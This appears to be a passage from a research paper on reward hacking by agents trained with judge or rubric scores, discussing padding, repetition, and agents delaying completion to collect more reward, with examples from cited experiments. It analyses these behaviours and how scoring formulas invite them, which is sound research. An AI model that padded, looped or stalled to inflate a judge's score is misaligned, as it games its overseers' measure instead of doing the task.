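The repetition and padding in these experiments occurred within a single critique, list, story or reply. An agent acting over many turns might also repeat its actions to get a higher score from a judge, but this is conjecture. The closest evidence comes from the dialogue models that copied recent turns, but copying an earlier turn is different from prolonging a conversation to collect more reward.

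Whether such loops are likely seems to depend on the scoring formula. Suppose a research agent's reward is the recall of its final report against an expert's list of findings. The agent then has a reason to put off finishing while further searches might turn up another finding, but no reason to repeat a failed search, which is unlikely to add one. Looping would raise the reward if the judge counted duplicate findings as matches, or if it scored every turn for similarity and the program added up the scores.

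In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with a film-trailer agent, the judge scored each turn without a reference text. The agent often kept gathering evidence until it ran out of turns. This supports the prediction that judged agents will delay, but it isn't evidence that they will repeat the same actions.

Programs already use rubric scores to train agents for research and planning. Motwani and colleagues point out that a single score at the end of such a task covers many decisions as well as many criteria. They propose starting with the first stage of the task, such as collecting sources, and adding later stages along with their criteria. They have not yet tested this on agents.
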